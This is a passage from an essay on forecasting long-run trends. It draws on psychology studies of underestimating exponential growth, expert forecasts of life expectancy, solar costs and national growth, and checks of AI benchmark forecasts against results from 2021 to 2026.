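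Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data for 26 systems without assuming that tasks get harder for AI in proportion to the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and otherwise rises roughly as METR assumed, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They don't dispute the exponential growth. If they are right, the later doublings required larger gains in ability than many of the earlier ones, which counts against the objection that the time horizon exaggerates recent progress.

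Ge and colleagues also built a second model that treats the horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for step-by-step reasoning. It places the first inflection in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's seven-month doubling until about 3 July 2026, then flattens.

The first half of that forecast was too low. METR had put GPT-5.1 Codex Max at 2 hours 42 minutes. Doubling every seven months from there gives roughly six hours by July, but METR had already reported at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. The flattening is harder to check. METR's November results suggest that rapid growth continued, while Naam's estimates for real work at OpenAI are the best evidence for flattening.

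For the second model, Ge and colleagues prove that a product of staggered S-curves keeps growing until the last curve bends, so an apparently smooth trend may depend on a new technique arriving before the old one is exhausted. They leave open whether another advance as large as reasoning is coming. A forecaster who doubts it can estimate the probability of a gap between techniques and use that as her chance of a slowdown, without guessing a ceiling from data that don't show one.

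## Studies of people extending and adjusting trends

Forecasters who extend a trend by eye, or choose a figure that feels right, may without noticing flatten it as much as a fitted damped trend would. They have no parameter like φ to show how much they have flattened it. Psychologists have been measuring this tendency since the 1970s.

In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria gave students a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked them to estimate by intuition its value five years later. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so continuing the trend gives about 22,000. Ninety percent of the students guessed less than half of that, and in some versions of the task two-thirds guessed less than a tenth. Explaining exponential growth to people beforehand didn't help, and people with daily experience of growth processes did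 no better.

A simple formula describes these guesses well. If the true series grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people behave as if it grew by

α × e^(βb).

Here β is the share of the true exponent that people take into account, and α is their general willingness to name large numbers. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar) reports that for most people β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. With α at 1, people would expect the pollution index to reach about 400 if they saw the numbers and about 180 if they saw the graph. With the same values of β, they would expect the invented series to reach 15 (numbers) or 11 (graph) in three years, instead of 80.

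Professional forecasters are unlikely to make errors this large, because they can use a calculator. Subjects in the follow-up experiments had 20 or 30 seconds for each problem. The right answer is also somewhat uncertain, since five numbers aren't enough to establish that growth is exponential. Wagenaar and Timmers show in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* that the simplest polynomial through 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 reaches only 2,625 four years later, compared with about 8,100 for the exponential. But a line fitted to their subjects' answers gives only about 440, so the choice of curve can't explain most of the shortfall.

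Wagenaar and Timmers tested whether more data would help. They showed 128 psychology students the same stretch of growth as three, five or seven points. The fitted answers were about 780 with three points and 320 with seven, so the extra data made the guesses worse. They had predicted this because they thought people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring values, which shrink as more points fill the same stretch. If this theory is right, a forecaster may expect less growth from a chart of monthly figures than from a chart of yearly ones.

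### The same growth in a different form

People do much better when the numbers fall. Timmers and Wagenaar showed exponentially shrinking series to students in Utrecht, and the typical β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65. The best quarter of the students were close to the correct answers. Other students had to say when a falling series would reach a given level. The correct year was always 1980, and at least three-quarters of these students answered 1982 or earlier. A falling series has already covered most of the distance to its final value and can't go below zero, which limits how far off a guess can be.

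Forecasters usually see the cost of a technology as a falling series and its performance as a rising one. Someone forecasting dollars per calculation may therefore flatten the trend less than someone forecasting calculations per dollar, although the data are the same.

People also estimate exponential growth more accurately when they learn the doubling time instead of the percentage growth rate. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, an experiment about a spreading disease, one group learned that cases were growing by 26 percent a day. Their median estimate was 15,000 cases, about six doublings below the correct figure of roughly one million. Another group learned that cases doubled every three days, which is almost the same rate. Their median estimate was 256,000, about two doublings too low. With slower growth, the group that learned the doubling time slightly overestimated the total.

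People sometimes underestimate how fast something has grown even before they try to forecast it. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports a March 2020 study in which people estimated how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of the past five days. Their estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and formed nearly a straight line. On average, they underestimated the growth that had already happened by 46 percent. A forecaster who relies on her memory of a trend may therefore extend a growth rate that is already too low. Most participants in an experiment for *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011) made a similar mistake about the future, expecting savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years.

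Plotting the series on a logarithmic scale can reduce underestimation, since it turns exponential growth into a straight line. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, found that 521 people extended straight lines precisely and with little bias. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people forecast epidemics far too low on a linear scale but were close to the correct values on a logarithmic one. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, however, people overestimated growth on the logarithmic scale and often misread its minor tick marks. The type of chart matters too. ScienceAlert describes a British study in which more than 4,000 people forecast a fictitious company's sales and consistently gave lower figures when they saw the past sales as bars.

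A logarithmic chart therefore removes much of the error but may introduce an error in the opposite direction. When the growth rate is known, multiplying is safer than judging from a chart.

### Why people draw trends too flat

Subjects in the exponential growth experiments were often told to assume that nothing would stop the process, so a low answer was a mistake. Other psychologists have asked people what they expect to happen next, and a low answer to that question might be sensible.

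*Intuitive time-series extrapolation* (Eggleton, 1982) and *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals* (Lawrence and Makridakis, 1989) studied how people forecast series that rose or fell with random noise around the trend. Forecasts were too low for rising series and too high for falling ones. Psychologists call this trend damping, by analogy with the statistical method, and it occurs even when the underlying trend is a straight line. This seems to conflict with the nearly unbiased lines Ciccione and colleagues found. The tasks may account for some of the difference, because a scatterplot encourages people to fit a line through all the points, while a sales history encourages them to think about what happens next.

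One explanation for trend damping is anchoring. A person starts from the last value, adjusts in the direction of the trend and stops too soon. In the invented series, she would start at 10, adjust upward and settle on a forecast below 80. If this is why a forecaster feels that a trend must slow, the feeling is not evidence about the future, because she would have it about any rising series. She should calculate the trend and ignore the feeling.

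In *Trend damping*, Harvey and Reimers (2013) tested whether people forecast less change than a trend implies because they anchor on the last value and adjust too little from it. Their forecasts would then always fall between the last value and the trend. But when a series had a shallow slope, or was already levelling off, people forecast more change than the trend implied, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

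Trend damping could also be an artefact of the experiments. People who see many series in one session may pull each forecast towards the average slope, which would flatten steep trends and steepen shallow ones. Harvey and Reimers found that forecasts for a given series depended on the other series in the session. In the same way, a forecaster at work who has just forecast ten benchmarks whose scores are levelling off near 100 percent may flatten the eleventh series even though it has no ceiling.

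People who forecast from only one series still flattened steep trends and exaggerated shallow ones, so the other series in a session can't fully explain these errors. Harvey and Reimers concluded that people bring expectations from outside the laboratory, where steep trends usually flatten. Unlike anchoring, this explanation accounts for the errors in both directions. But they reached it largely by ruling out the alternatives, so an explanation that nobody has tested could still be correct.

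If they are right, a forecaster's feeling that a trend must slow reflects a rough average of the trends she has seen, so it contains some information about trends in general but not about the one she is forecasting. It should work reasonably well for monthly sales, since statistical damping improved forecasts for many business series, but badly for the costs of steadily improving technologies, which showed no significant slowing for about a decade in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts. A series that doubles every year is also much steeper than most trends people encounter, so her experience will strongly incline her to expect it to slow.

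A forecaster who feels certain that the trend will slow can ask whether she would have felt the same three years ago. If she would have, and the trend didn't slow, the feeling probably comes from the steepness of the line rather than from anything new about the tasks.

### Managers who change the computer's forecast

Outside the laboratory, people often start from a computer's forecast. Fildes, Goodwin, Lawrence and Nikolopoulos (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. In each company, software forecast demand for individual products, and planners could then adjust the forecasts for factors the software didn't include, such as a promotion. The researchers had both forecasts for each product, so they could see whether the software's or the planners' was closer to actual sales.

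On average, the adjustments improved accuracy in three of the four companies. The results also depended on what kind of adjustment the planners made.

| Adjustment | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Larger | Tended to bring greater improvements |
| Smaller | Often made the forecast worse |
| Downward | Much more likely to improve the forecast |
| Upward | Less likely to improve it, and more often in the wrong direction |

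Planners probably have better reasons for large adjustments than for small ones. A planner who halves a forecast usually knows something definite, such as that a large customer has left, while one who cuts it by 3 percent may be reacting to noise in last month's sales or may feel obliged to change any forecast they check. Fildes and colleagues attributed the poor results of upward adjustments to optimism.

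Franses and Legerstee studied a pharmaceutical company whose experts adjusted sales forecasts from a statistical model. In *Properties of expert adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts* (2009), they report that the experts changed most of the forecasts and raised them more often than they lowered them. In *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?* (2010), they report that the adjusted forecasts were at best about as good as the model's, a less favourable result than that of the four-company study. The experts appeared to give their own judgement too much weight, and they changed too many forecasts to have had special knowledge about each one.

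Language models can now also make this kind of adjustment. *Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that pairs each series of numbers with text that a good forecast needs to take into account, such as a description of a coming event or a physical limit. A simple method of prompting language models outperformed all the other methods tested, including purely statistical ones, although the models sometimes made serious errors. As with the planners, the advantage came from specific information missing from the numbers. The benchmark doesn't test whether a language model should lower a forecast because a field is getting harder.

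### What carries over to a long trend

An allowance for difficulty differs in several ways from a planner's adjustment, although these results are sometimes taken as general support for expert judgement. Most importantly, a planner who raises the March forecast for a shampoo because a supermarket will halve its price that month is adding information the software lacks, whereas rising difficulty is already reflected in the slope of the fitted trend. A forecaster who knows that a laboratory will lose half its budget next year is in a position much more like the planner's.

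Planners also get quick feedback. A planner who forecasts monthly sales for hundreds of products can find out within a year whether her adjustments help, while someone who lowers a three-year forecast waits three years for one result and may have changed her method by then. If planners still make small adjustments that reduce accuracy despite monthly feedback, there is little reason to expect better from forecasters who get almost no feedback.

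The success of downward adjustments in sales forecasting may not support setting medians below the trend in technology forecasting. Those adjustments probably did well because sales staff have reasons to be hopeful and colleagues don't want to hear a lower forecast, so a planner is likely to lower one only with good evidence. Forecasters of technology may face the opposite pressure, since a low forecast often sounds more responsible than a high one. Where that is true, a forecaster needs less evidence to go below the trend than above it, and her downward adjustments may be the careless ones.

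The result about size applies better here. Lowering the invented series from 80 to 64 is a small adjustment relative to the spread, only about a third of it. Like other small adjustments, such an allowance also tends to be based on a general impression instead of a known event. The company data can't show that it would fail over three years, but they suggest that a forecaster without a specific reason should leave the forecast unchanged, and that one with a specific reason will often need to change it by more.

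### Flattening the same trend twice

A forecast can easily include both instinctive flattening and a deliberate allowance. Suppose the forecaster extends the chart of the invented series by eye to 60 and takes this as the trend. She then remembers that the remaining tasks are harder and takes off 20 percent, which brings her to 48. She believes she has allowed 0.32 doublings for difficulty, but her median is 0.74 doublings below the trend she would have calculated.

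The table shows how the two reductions combine. The last column gives the chance of a serious slowdown that would justify the final median, calculated with the earlier formula and assuming a spread of one doubling and no chance of a speed-up.

| Trend as she draws it | Median after taking off 20% | Distance below the calculated trend | Chance of a slowdown this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 64 | 0.32 doublings | 20% |
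| 70 | 56 | 0.51 doublings | 28% |
| 60 | 48 | 0.74 doublings | 35% |
| 50 | 40 | 1.00 doublings | 41% |

If asked for the chance of a slowdown, she might say 20 percent and believe that her forecast matched it. If Harvey and Reimers are right, she drew the line at 60 because she believes steep trends usually flatten, and then took off 20 percent for the same reason.

Misremembering the growth rate can have the same effect, even without a chart. If she recalls growth of 80 percent a year when it was really 100, she will get a trend value of 58, which will look objective because she calculated it. Two people can also each contribute part of the error. An analyst draws the trend a little flat, and a manager who assumes that the figure is a plain extrapolation lowers it for difficulty. They would not notice the total reduction unless they compared the final number with a calculated trend, since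 neither of them was especially cautious.

The main safeguard is to calculate the trend from the recorded data before choosing a median, which the forecaster needs to do anyway if she wants to score her allowance later. She can also measure her own tendency to flatten trends by extending the series by eye and writing down where it ends before she does the calculation. If she draws 60 and calculates 80, she has unintentionally flattened the trend by 0.42 doublings, which is more than the allowance she planned to make.

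## Expert forecasts of life expectancy, solar power and national growth

Demographers, energy modellers and economists have published long-range forecasts for decades, so their records help show whether expecting a trend to slow makes forecasts more accurate. Demographers repeatedly proposed limits that life expectancy soon passed, though the gains did eventually slow. Energy modellers expected solar costs to fall much more slowly than they had been falling. Forecasters of national growth made the opposite mistake and expected booms to last longer than they did.

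### Ceilings that people kept passing

Life expectancy at birth usually means the average age a newborn would reach if this year's death rates lasted for their whole life. Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, found that each year's highest national figure had risen by three months a year for 160 years. Because this trend is linear, the errors below are in years of life instead of doublings.

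Experts repeatedly expected life expectancy to level off. In 1928 the statistician Louis Dublin put the highest possible life expectancy at just under 65. According to Our World in Data's *The rise of maximum life expectancy*, New Zealand had already passed 65 by then, and life expectancy passed the limits experts proposed within five years of publication, on average. If the highest national life expectancy was 65 in 1928 and kept rising at its usual pace, Dublin's limit was 15 years too low 60 years later.

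The pessimists often had a sensible argument. By the 1960s, rich countries had nearly eliminated the infectious diseases that used to kill many of their people, and many experts thought there was little left to gain. They were right that this source of gains was running out, but they didn't foresee the progress against heart disease that, as *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* recounts, brought substantial further improvements.

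The line may be less straight than it looks. Some demographers see several segments with different slopes, and they distrust some of the early data. New Zealand's figures up to 1925, for example, left out the Māori population and covered a small, selective group of immigrants. This makes Dublin's limit look less mistaken, though the record later rose far above it.

A ceiling is also a much bolder forecast than a median somewhat below the trend. Someone who expected record life expectancy to rise 20 percent more slowly than before would have forecast a gain of four years over two decades instead of five, and would have missed by one year. The broken ceilings are strong evidence against forecasting that the rise will stop. They are weaker evidence against forecasting a small slowdown, although doing so would have made the forecast slightly worse for as long as the trend held.

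### The slowdown since 1990

In 1990 S. Jay Olshansky, a public-health researcher, argued that life expectancy was approaching a ceiling of about 85 and that the largest gains were over. UIC Today's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing* describes a 2024 follow-up in which he and his colleagues examined Hong Kong, the United States and eight of the longest-lived countries from 1990 to 2019 and found that gains had slowed. He said the answer was "exactly as we had predicted", which Smithsonian Magazine's *Human lifespan might be about to hit a ceiling, experts say* also quotes. The data support his prediction of a slowdown but don't yet establish a ceiling, because life expectancy in developed countries was still rising.

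The slowdown is large even in Hong Kong, whose population now lives longest. According to *Understanding the Increase in Life Expectancy in Hong Kong*, women there gained 2.13 years of life expectancy from 1986 to 1995, but only 1.29 years from 1996 to 2005 and 1.24 from 2006 to 2015. The later gains are about half of what an increase of three months per year would give.

This could happen even if medicine kept improving as fast as before. Preventing an infant's death adds about eighty years to a life, while preventing a death at 85 adds only a few. As deaths become concentrated in old age, the same percentage fall in death rates adds fewer years to life expectancy. Olshansky and his colleagues calculated the effect in an abstract quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century*. In the longest-lived populations, death rates at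 65 and over fell by about 30 percent between 1990 and 2019. An equal fall over the next three decades would add only about 2.5 years to life expectancy, compared with 7.5 on the old trend.

Life expectancy therefore behaves somewhat like a test score near 100 percent. If a forecaster extends the trend in death rates at each age and then converts the results into life expectancy, the slowdown appears without a separate adjustment.

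Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, forecast cohort life expectancy for 23 rich countries. This is the average length of life of people born in a given year, and it doesn't assume that one year's death rates will last. Among people born between 1900 and 1938, the highest national figure rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. For people born between 1939 and 2000, the forecast gain is 0.22 to 0.29 years, depending on which of six methods is used. On the old trend, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average, but none of the six methods forecasts an average of 100 for any birth year up to 2000.

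Andrade and colleagues also worked out which ages the gains came from. The table gives their results for Switzerland, in years of life expectancy gained per birth year.

| Age at which death rates fell | Born 1900–1938 | Born 1939–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 5 to 20 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 20 to 40 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Over 60 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| All ages | 0.52 | 0.20 |

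More than half of the slowdown comes from children under five, whose death rates are now so low that they can't fall much further in absolute terms. Everyone in the study had already reached 20, so this part is observed, not forecast. If death rates at later ages fell twice as fast as forecast, the Swiss gain would recover only to 0.32 years.

The forecasts for older ages are less secure. Andrade and colleagues tested five of their methods with hindcasts for people born between 1919 and 1938, and three tended to forecast too low. Lee–Carter, a standard method in demography, was 2.37 years too low on average, which is 79 percent of the gap between its new forecast and the old trend. Most of the slowdown it predicts could therefore be its usual error. The most accurate method missed by only 0.36 years. It predicts the mildest slowdown of the six, but its new forecast is still 2.75 years below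 the trend.

Vaupel and two colleagues had argued in *Demographic Perspectives on the Rise of Longevity* (2020) that the trend in the leading countries was continuing. The record can keep rising while individual countries slow down, if new leaders keep overtaking old ones. Oeppen and Vaupel had used this point in 2002 to explain why life expectancy seemed to be levelling off in various countries. The point is a weaker reply to Olshansky, because most of the places he studied were the leaders.

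Other replies accept the slowdown but doubt that it will last. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* points out that life expectancy is still rising in parts of Spain, northern Italy and Switzerland. It suggests that better treatment of cancer or dementia could revive progress elsewhere, as advances against heart disease did after the 1960s. That is possible, but a forecaster would need to estimate how likely it is, and the earlier revival is only one case.

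### The cost of expecting a slowdown for 160 years

Suppose a forecaster had always expected the life expectancy record to rise at half its usual pace. Every 20 years from 1840, she forecast a gain of 2.5 years over the next 20 instead of five. By 2000, all eight of her forecasts would have been about 2.5 years too low, while the trend would have been roughly right each time. If the pace then halved for good, her forecasts would become accurate and the trend's would be about 2.5 years too high, but her total error would not fall to the level of the trend's until 2160. Someone who adopted the same rule in 1990 would have a smaller total error than the trend much sooner.

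She could have done better by tracking where the gains came from. A demographer can calculate how much life expectancy would rise if nobody died before the age of 20. Falling death rates under 20 supplied more than half of the Swiss gains for people born before 1939. Once little gain remains possible there, the trend can continue only if gains at older ages speed up. This calculation would have given her a specific reason to go below the trend and a rough date to start. It could still have misled her in the 1960s, when gains at older ages did speed up.

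### Solar costs and the models that got them wrong

The trend in solar power was shorter than the one in life expectancy but much faster. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that solar costs had fallen by about 10 percent a year for several decades. The energy that solar panels supplied grew by 44 percent a year for 30 years, so each doubling took a little under two years.

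Way and colleagues compared the fall in costs between 2010 and 2020 with 2,905 projections from nine teams that model the energy system and the economy together. Governments and the UN's climate panel rely on such models. The table shows costs relative to a 2010 value of 100.

| | Fall per year | Cost in 2020 | Too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 77 | 2.0 doublings |
| Just above the fastest projected fall | 6% | 54 | 1.5 doublings |
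| Approximate long-run trend | 10% | 35 | 0.8 doublings |
| Actual | 15% | 20 | – |

The trend figure makes trend extrapolation look slightly better than it was, because the long-run rate includes the 2010s. But Way and colleagues also cite a forecast made in 2010 with a plain experience curve. It was far closer to the actual cost in 2020 than any of the modelling teams' projections from that time. Way and colleagues favour a version of the same method, so they aren't neutral judges of it, but their preference doesn't change the size of the projections' errors.

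The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, made similar errors, repeatedly projecting solar costs that were too high and installations that were too low. The two errors reinforce each other, because people install fewer panels when they are expensive, and costs fall more slowly when fewer are installed.

The agency's best-known scenario, though, assumes that governments carry out the policies they have already adopted or announced. If they later introduce more support for solar, installations can exceed the scenario even if it correctly described the effect of the earlier policies. The modelling teams call their results projections to show that they don't mean them as forecasts, so a critic who scores one as a median forecast is judging it by a standard the teams didn't set out to meet.

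That defence explains only part of the error. Way and colleagues compared actual electricity costs with projections from the agency and the modelling teams, using the scenarios with the strongest climate policies and the fastest innovation. Even in those scenarios, projected costs were consistently far above the historical trend. Unexpected new policies can hardly explain the error in scenarios that already assumed the strongest policies.

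The way modellers build the models explains more of it. Many models choose the cheapest path with perfect knowledge of future costs. If modellers only added an experience curve, that path would require building solar faster than is physically possible. They prevent this by limiting the rate of building and by setting floor costs, below which the price cannot fall. Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence for these floors, and actual solar costs have repeatedly fallen below them, just as record life expectancy rose above Dublin's ceiling.

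### Asking energy experts directly

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested forecasts from specialists and statistical models against the actual 2019 costs of several energy technologies. The specialists gave forecasts rather than scenarios, through expert elicitation, in which researchers interview or survey specialists and ask for a range of values with probabilities attached. The models' medians were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges were more likely to contain them.

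All the methods, including the models, underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. On this evidence, lowering the forecasts to allow for difficulty would have increased the typical error. But the comparison covers ten years at most, and the technologies shared a decade of climate policy and cheap manufacturing, so they provide far fewer independent tests than there are technologies.

Experts do update their forecasts when costs surprise them. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that in 2020 wind specialists expected costs in 2050 to be about half of what specialists had predicted in a 2015 survey. They may have been correcting an old error or overreacting to a run of falling costs, and we won't know which until 2050 costs are known.

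Specialists may be more useful when the question is closer to what they know. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work in which researchers asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much each unit had to be customised for its site. The researchers then looked up how quickly costs had fallen for technologies of that type. The resulting ranges overlapped with historical costs for solar and wind power by 83 to 100 percent. An engineer's sense that the remaining problems are hard might similarly help match a technology to past cases, but it would be a mistake to lower a forecast directly because of it.

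### Fast-growing countries slow down

Experts who forecast national growth expected it to slow less than it did. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, compared each country's growth in income per person in one decade with its growth in the next. The correlation between neighbouring decades was between 0.24 and 0.36, so growth in one decade explained at most 13 percent of the differences between countries' growth in the next. It was almost unrelated to growth two decades later.

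They turned this into a forecast by regression. In its simplest form,

forecast = average + b × (recent growth − average).

The formula extends the trend if b is 1 and makes no use of the country's past growth if b is 0. Pritchett and Summers found that b is about 0.3 over a decade. Average growth is around 2 percent a year, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. China grew by 9.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2010, so the formula gives about 4.3 percent a year for a later decade. Their fuller version, which also accounts for how poor a country still is, gives 5 percent.

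When b is this low, forecasting the average for every country is more accurate than extending each country's recent growth. With a correlation of 0.3 and the same standard deviation in both decades, extending the trend gives a typical error of 2.4 percentage points a year, compared with 2.0 for the average and 1.9 for the regression.

| Forecast growth in income per person, per year | China | India |
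|---|---|---|
| Continuing the 2000–2010 trend | 9.7% | 6.0% |
| OECD, 2011–2030 | 6.6% | 6.7% |
| International Monetary Fund, 2014–2018 | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Regression, 2013–2023 | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| Regression, 2023–2033 | 3.3% | 3.9% |

Because differences in growth rates compound, China's economy would reach $60 trillion in 2033 if its earlier growth continued, compared with $21 trillion under the regression, a gap of one and a half doublings. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had already lowered its forecast for China, and its forecasts across all countries moved towards the average, but only about 70 percent as far as past data justified.

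China's growth slowed, but less than the regression predicted. Officially reported growth was about 6 to 7 percent a year in the second half of the 2010s, closer to the IMF's forecast than to Pritchett and Summers's. They had allowed for this, since countries growing faster than average kept more of their speed than the overall b implies. For those countries b averaged 0.44 after 1980, compared with only 0.07 for slow-growing countries. The case for moving forecasts towards the average comes from the record of 142 countries, so China alone neither strongly supports nor refutes it.

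### Why this isn't an allowance for difficulty

Pritchett and Summers explain why growth will slow: "Mainly, because that is what rapid growth does." They don't claim that growth gets harder. They are more confident that a slowdown will come than about its cause or date. A country's luck in an exceptional decade might be high export prices or a well-timed reform.

Regression to the mean also raises some forecasts. In the early 2000s many people were pessimistic about Africa, but African countries then made up most of the world's fastest-growing economies. A forecaster who lowered every country's growth forecast because development gets harder would have been right about the countries that were already booming, but the forecasts for these African countries would have been too low.

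A version of the difficulty argument can be made about national growth. A poor country can copy existing technology, but as it catches up it has to invent more. In one of Pritchett and Summers's regressions for 2000 to 2010, doubling a country's income lowers its expected annual growth by about 0.4 percentage points. But for most of the earlier period, richer countries had grown slightly faster, if anything. Growth rates tended to return to the average in every decade Pritchett and Summers examined, so this tendency supports a lower forecast much better than the difficulty argument does.

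They also found that booms often end abruptly. Brazil's economy grew by more than 5 percent a year from 1967 to 1980 and then stagnated for a long time. A forecaster who expects breaks like this should widen the lower tail as well as lower the median.

### How much of a growth rate lasts

The most useful quantity to compare across these fields is probably b, which measures how much of an unusual growth rate tends to persist into the next period. If b is close to 1, a forecaster should stay near the trend, and if it is 0.3, she should move most of the way from the trend to the average. She can estimate b from past data without judging whether the remaining tasks look hard.

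For technologies whose costs are already falling steadily, Way and colleagues describe the rates of improvement as remarkably consistent, and Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts showed no significant bias for about a decade. Solar's inputs also kept growing, as people built more panels every year. The rise in record life expectancy lasted much longer than the solar trend or any national boom, and it was steadier than most national figures because the leading country changed over time. It began to falter when falling death rates among the young, one of its main sources, could no longer add much.

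A forecaster should also ask why she is looking at a particular series. People asked about China's growth in 2013 because it had been extraordinary, which is when regression to the mean matters most. By contrast, extending Denmark's pre-1916 growth trend for 94 years predicts its 2010 income per person to within about 1 percent. Pritchett and Summers point out that Denmark had been growing at 1.9 percent a year, close to the world average, so extending the trend and returning to the average gave the same forecast. Denmark is also easy to pick today because it stayed rich, unlike Argentina, which had about the same income per person as Germany in 1890.

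### The danger of famous failures

The solar example has the same selection problem. Way and colleagues note that most technologies show no lasting fall in cost. The cost of capturing carbon dioxide hasn't fallen in 50 years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive. Nuclear power grew about as fast in the 1970s as solar and wind have recently, then levelled off. A forecaster who went below the trend for nuclear power in 1975 would have been right, but that success is less memorable than the agency's failure with solar.

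Fossil fuels are an even less dramatic case, with inflation-adjusted prices about where they were 140 years ago. Companies used up the accessible deposits and had to turn to increasingly difficult ones, but their methods of finding and extracting fuel improved enormously. A forecaster who predicted no change in price would have done well over the long run.

A collection of broken life expectancy ceilings can't show how often forecasts of a slowdown fail, because someone chose the examples to show that ceilings break. Paul Samuelson's textbook supports the opposite lesson, that forecasts of continued fast growth fail, just as well. In 1961 it gave the Soviet Union a substantial chance of overtaking the American economy by the 1980s, which didn't happen.

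The comparison of 142 countries is better evidence because it includes ordinary cases as well as famous ones. Meng and colleagues' study shares some of that strength because it covers several energy technologies, not just the one that did best. But it covers only one decade, and a forecaster who concluded from it that experts are always too pessimistic about energy would have been badly wrong about nuclear power.

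## Forecasts of AI progress checked against results, 2021 to 2026

AI forecasts can be checked much sooner than forecasts of life expectancy or national growth. Since 2021 several groups have predicted how AI systems would score on benchmarks a year or more later, and many of the results are now known. Most of the medians were too low. A median can be too low even if the forecaster made no allowance for tasks getting harder, so these misses aren't necessarily evidence against setting a median below the trend.

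In the invented series, three forecasters could all predict 64 when recent growth points to 80. The first calculates 80 and subtracts 20 percent because the remaining tasks are harder. The second extends the growth rate from a longer window, 86 percent a year, without adjusting it. The third ignores the past values and picks 64 because it sounds about right. If the series ends at 80, all three miss by 0.32 doublings, but only the first forecaster's miss is evidence against lowering a forecast to allow for difficulty.

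### The contests of 2021 and 2022

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a forecasting contest on four AI benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best system then scored about 7 percent. The median forecast for mid-2022 was 12.7 percent, but the result was 50.3 percent, roughly what the forecasters had expected for 2025. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, the forecast was 57.1 percent and the result was 67.5 percent. The forecasts were slightly too low on a video benchmark and about four points too high on one that tests whether deliberately altered images can fool a system.

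MATH was only a few months old, so the forecasters had almost no trend to extend. Their 38-point miss is therefore mostly evidence about what people expect when they have to guess.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, checked the forecasts from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus and also found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks. The tournament offered cash prizes, so carelessness is a less likely explanation.

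The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Hadshar, 169 people made forecasts over four months. About half were subject experts, and the rest were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on earlier questions, mostly about geopolitics. The institute scored the near-term questions in 2025. On four questions about AI, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and the experts had given 24.6 percent.

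One of those questions asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Gizmodo's *Big tech says superintelligent AI is in sight* reports that the experts expected it in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025.

Superforecasters usually do well by starting from how often similar events have happened and adjusting only for a good reason. For a gold medal, there was no obvious set of similar events. A general habit of expecting slow change would then make the forecast date later, even if no one had extended a trend or judged how hard the problems were. Participants had to write down their reasons, which could help separate these causes, but the forecast dates don't show how much each reason moved them.

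### What 421 people expected of 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to forecast the coming year. The 421 respondents weren't typical of the public or of AI researchers. Epoch AI reports that the website recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter, and that half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. If optimism about AI were enough to prevent low forecasts, this group should have avoided them.

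| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Value after o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
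| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | – | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, but the 40 percent in the table for FrontierMath combines answers given before and after OpenAI announced o3, which happened while the survey was open. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, people who answered before the announcement gave a median for the end of 2025 that o3 had passed before the end of 2024. Those who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts. The earlier respondents started from a score of 2 percent that was about to rise to 24, which is enough to explain why their forecasts were far too low, whatever they believed about the difficulty of mathematics.

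The RE-Bench result is also less certain than it looks. It comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks a stronger system might have scored higher.

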